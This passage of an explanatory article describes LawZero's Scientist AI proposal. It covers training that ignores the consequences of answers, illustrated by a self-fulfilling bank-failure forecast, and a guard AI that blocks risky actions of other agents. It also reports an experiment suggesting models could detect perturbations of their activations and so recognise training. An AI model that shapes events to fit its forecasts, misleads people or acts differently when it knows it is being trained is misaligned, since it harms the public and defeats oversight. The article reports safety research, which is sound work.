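The other change is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers. For example, a system might forecast whether a bank will fail, and the bank's customers might believe whatever it publishes. If it forecasts 40%, some of them withdraw their money and the bank fails 40% of the time. If it forecasts 95%, they panic and the bank fails 95% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but if the trainer scores forecasts by their squared error, a self-fulfilling forecast *p* has an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for the first and about 0.05 for the second. Training on these outcomes would teach the system to cause panics. LawZero would reward it only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, so influencing events would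 not increase its reward.

From this, Bengio's team argues that training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to mislead people in a coordinated way across many answers. Training does not push it towards this, and penalises the inaccuracy it would require. The argument depends on stated assumptions, and the team has proposed experiments to test them.

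Karnofsky's tool AI of 2012 was a similar idea, and it raised the same worry that someone can turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. LawZero says the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. It is now researching such agents.

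LawZero also wants to use the predictor as a guard that estimates the chance that another AI's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. If the guard allows any action with a risk below 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes a million actions just under the limit will cause about 100 harmful events. The limit would have to be far lower, and the guard would have to be accurate about very rare events, for which it has the least data.

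By late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three works. Two are general accounts of the danger and of the Scientist AI. The third is an experiment on existing models from other developers, with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked which sentence they had disturbed. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some forms of training involve similar disturbances, so a model might use them to recognise that it is in training. The experiment did not test the Scientist AI, and LawZero has not published a working version of that system. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

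Bengio accepts that the guard must be at least as intelligent as the AI it watches. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero started with $30 million, in an industry worth roughly $1 trillion. He plans to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he said in January 2026 that he had been desperate three years earlier but was increasingly confident that this could happen within a reasonable time.

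The best objection is that the companies he would have to persuade want agents. LawZero says its method involves no trade-off between safety and accuracy, but customers are paying for AI that gets work done. Rewarding models for completing tasks has also been very effective. Time notes that the top score on a test of real software problems rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. LawZero has not yet shown that a predictor trained without such rewards can keep up.

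As well as pursuing this research, Bengio calls for companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. A halt would also give LawZero time to find out whether its design works.
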